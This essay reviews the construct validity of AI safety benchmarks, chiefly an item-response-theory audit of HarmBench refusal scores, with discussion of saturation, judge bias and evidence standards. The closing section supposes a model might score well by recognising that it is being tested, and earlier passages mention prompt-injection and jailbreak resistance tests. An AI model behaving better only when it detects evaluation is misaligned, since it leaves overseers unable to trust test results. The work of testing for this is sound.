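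Two tests can agree just because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore recommend measuring several constructs by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of one construct should agree even when the methods differ (*convergent* evidence), and they should agree with each other more than with measures of other constructs (*discriminant* evidence). Suppose evaluators measure honesty and obedience, once with an AI judge and once from server logs. If the judge's honesty scores correlate at 0.7 with its obedience scores but at only 0.2 with the honesty scores from the logs, the judge's honesty scores probably reflect its biases more than the models' honesty. If a violation count measures safety, a model with fewer recorded violations should also look safer when evaluators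 use a different detector.

Existing safety benchmarks do rather badly on this test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often ranked the models differently from other benchmarks for the same concept, with many correlations near or below zero. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One measure of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one of its questions, for instance, the model is told only that two people go to the gym and must say which of them is strong. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or through poor reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl had warned that when two tests disagree, the fault may lie in either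 test or in the idea behind them. Desai and colleagues likewise say weak correlations may mean that safety concepts have several parts.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety. Llama 3.1 8B completed the least of the harmful tasks, so it ranked safest on that test. But it came second to last at resisting instructions planted by an attacker, and as a judge of other agents' transcripts it had a specificity of only 4%, the lowest of the models. The harmful-task score doesn't distinguish refusing from failing, so Llama may have ranked safest because it is a small model that struggles with long tasks of any kind. There was some evidence that the test does measure safety, since models that scored as safer on it also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge,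 with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a judgement about how well the evidence supports the conclusions and actions people base on a score. Michael Kane, as Wang and colleagues summarise him, holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score. Someone who calls a model "safer" therefore has to say what decision the word is meant to support. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding where to act first needs the burden estimate, but a school choosing between the two models should ignore it.

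Under a stricter condition that Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set in 2004, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A violation count would therefore measure safety only if safety is a real property of models and having more of it causes them to commit fewer violations. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) started from this account when they audited a widely used safety benchmark in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*.

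### Looking for a tendency to refuse

HELM Safety, a public ranking run by Stanford researchers, combines five benchmarks into one safety score. Stewart and colleagues looked for a narrower property that seemed more likely to exist, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests, which they called *harmful refusal*. AI developers train models to refuse such requests, so this tendency could plausibly drive the scores. HELM Safety's developers do not explicitly claim to measure it.

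Four of the five benchmarks might measure harmful refusal. On three of them, however, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so high that the scores barely distinguished the models. This problem, called saturation, is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks.

That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models, the newest from November 2025, on 398 of its 400 items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two AI judges had rated each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks.

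Two models can get the same score by failing on different kinds of requests. Suppose, with these item counts, that Model A reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts but refuses the 298 other requests, while Model B reproduces none of the texts but complies with 100 of the other requests. Both models have 100 violations and a pass rate of 75%, but a customer worried about weapons or cybercrime should strongly prefer Model A, and a publisher might prefer Model B.

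### How a latent dimension is estimated

A *latent dimension* is a scale that researchers infer from a pattern of passes and failures. Item response theory does this by giving each model a position on the scale, written θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. Then

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose position equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its position is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3, so items with high discrimination separate models more sharply. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predicted chances match the actual passes and failures as closely as possible.

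In a version with several dimensions, each model has a position on each dimension, so it might be high on refusing direct requests and low on refusing copyright requests. Extra dimensions let the statistical model fit the data more closely, even when they correspond to nothing real. Stewart and colleagues therefore hid 20% of the responses, fitted each version to the rest, and tested how well it predicted the hidden ones. If a single tendency to refuse explained the responses, extra dimensions should have improved the predictions very little.

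They measured the errors by log-loss, where lower is better. The last column below converts log-loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version gave to what happened.

| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, discrimination varies between items | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, same discrimination for all items | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
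| Three dimensions, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The gain from 72% to 77% is moderate, but the three-dimensional version beat the best one-dimensional version in all five random splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues conclude that no single dimension accounts for the responses. They prefer three dimensions to seven because the simpler version predicts almost as well, but they do not claim to know the true number of dimensions.

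The result in the top row looks like a fitting problem. A model that lets discrimination vary between items includes equal discrimination as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least about as well, but the published figures imply that it fitted much worse. This doesn't affect the main comparison, which uses the best one-dimensional model, but it weakens a follow-up. Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and found that a model with separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests still beat a one-dimensional model, with log-losses of 0.278 and 0.293 respectively. The one-dimensional model in that comparison was of the type that had fitted badly on the full benchmark. The difference is also small, and they say it does not establish two distinct constructs.

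The evidence that copyright is a separate dimension is stronger. The dimensions for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that has not memorised a song's lyrics will not reproduce them, so it can pass the item even if it has no tendency to refuse.

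### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models

If harmful refusal alone determined the responses, two models with the same estimated tendency to refuse would be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues checked this by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each of three bands of estimated refusal. Psychologists use this method, called *differential item functioning*, to find exam questions that are harder for one group of equally able students than for another.

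The audit flagged 13 of the 398 items when it matched models on a single refusal score, and one when it matched them separately on each type of request. Much of the apparent difference between the developers may therefore come from adding unlike behaviours together. Part of it may still be real, because the separate scores come from the same items, and matching on them can hide a real difference.

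The small number of flags also depends on a strict cutoff. A looser cutoff should flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance. It flagged 94 with the single score and 50 with separate scores, so the differences shrank but didn't disappear. These results don't show that either developer's models are safer overall, because the method compares only models with similar estimated refusal.

### Does harmful refusal exist?

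Stewart and colleagues say they could not find a single harmful-refusal construct behind the HarmBench score. A tendency to refuse may still influence many of the items. The correlation of 0.785 between direct and contextual requests is what one would expect if the same tendency, along with something else, affected both. The researchers did not test whether refusal causes the scores, because a score that mixes several things already fails to measure refusal alone.

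The extra dimensions may also come partly from the judges. For example, if both judges often miss harmful answers to contextual requests, and some models give more of these missed answers than others, the results for those requests will follow a pattern of their own. A statistical model cannot distinguish this pattern from one caused by differences in the AI models' dispositions. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their data inherit any bias in the judges, and that HarmBench's original scoring system might have produced a different structure.

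Even if one dimension had been enough, it might not have measured refusal. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that dimensions inferred from capability benchmarks are often proxies for model size. An auditor who finds a single dimension still has to check what it is related to, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

### Two reviews of benchmark practice

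Few benchmark developers make even basic statistical checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model commits 30 violations in 400 runs and another commits 40 in 400. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points, so chance could easily explain it.

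Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity. The review covers work published up to 2024, and only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so its percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues' January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 81% test only predefined risks and just two look for entirely unforeseen ones. A statistical audit cannot make up for this, because it can only analyse the items a benchmark contains. If HarmBench has no item about some kind of harm, an audit cannot show how models behave there, however many dimensions it uses.

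Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify their scale. In the 79% that rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, a rude joke and instructions for making a nerve agent can each count as one failure.

Psychologists often fall short of their own standards too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

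### Does a benchmark need to measure one trait?

A benchmark can be useful without measuring any single trait. If a developer runs HarmBench on every new version of a model and failures on its 56 chemical and biological items rise from 2 to 20, the developer should investigate, whatever an audit shows about latent dimensions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) severely criticizes benchmarks but lists finding errors quickly during development among the purposes of evaluations. Borsboom's condition matters little for this use, because the developer only wants to know whether something has broken.

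The overall pass rate may still not show the problem. It will not change if the new version also has 18 fewer failures on copyright items. The developer needs results for each category, as Stewart and colleagues recommend.

Safety may also be a combination of traits that need not rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. A safety score could work the same way, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a mixed score can be enough for some purposes.

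I think this is a good defence of combined scores, but it makes the weights important. HarmBench weights each category by its number of items, so copyright makes up 25% of the score and chemical and biological harm 14%. Someone who uses the total to compare models accepts those weights, and would need to argue that the weights suit their decision.

### What evidence each claim needs

The evidence required depends on what somebody wants to infer from a violation count.

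| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can commit this violation | One confirmed case and a record of the conditions |
| The new version has become worse at this kind of task | The same items, detector and conditions for both versions, and a change larger than chance would explain |
| Model A breaks these rules less often than Model B in this test | The detector's error rates on each model, and a margin of error for the difference |
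| The model will break these rules at about this rate in use | The detector's error rates, tasks that resemble real use, and a comparison with rates after release |
| The model will do less harm in use | All the evidence for a forecast, plus rule coverage and the severity of each kind of harm |
| The model is disposed to behave safely | Agreement between different methods, and tests of other explanations for the low count |

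Comparing the score with rates measured after release provides *predictive* evidence. OpenAI did this when it checked its replay forecasts against real conversations. Choosing between models may require less evidence, since a test can rank models correctly even when its rates are wrong.

Forecasts of harm also need data on how often each kind of request occurs, and mistakes here can change which harms take priority. Yu and colleagues' table of expected exposure for Claude 3 Haiku lists violent extremism at about 1.15% of queries and sexual content at about 0.12%. But the refusal rates and request frequencies in the same table give about 0.15% for violent extremism and 0.9% for sexual content, which reverses their order.

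A claim about a model's disposition is the hardest to support because a model can have a low count for other reasons. It may be too weak to complete harmful tasks, it may recognise the test, or the detector may miss its violations. Evaluators can test each explanation. A weak model should also fail at harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A model that recognises tests should behave worse when evaluators remove the signs of testing, and a model whose violations go undetected should show more violations under a more sensitive detector. If all these predictions fail and different methods agree, it is reasonable to infer from a model's lower count that it is safer with respect to the kinds of harm tested.
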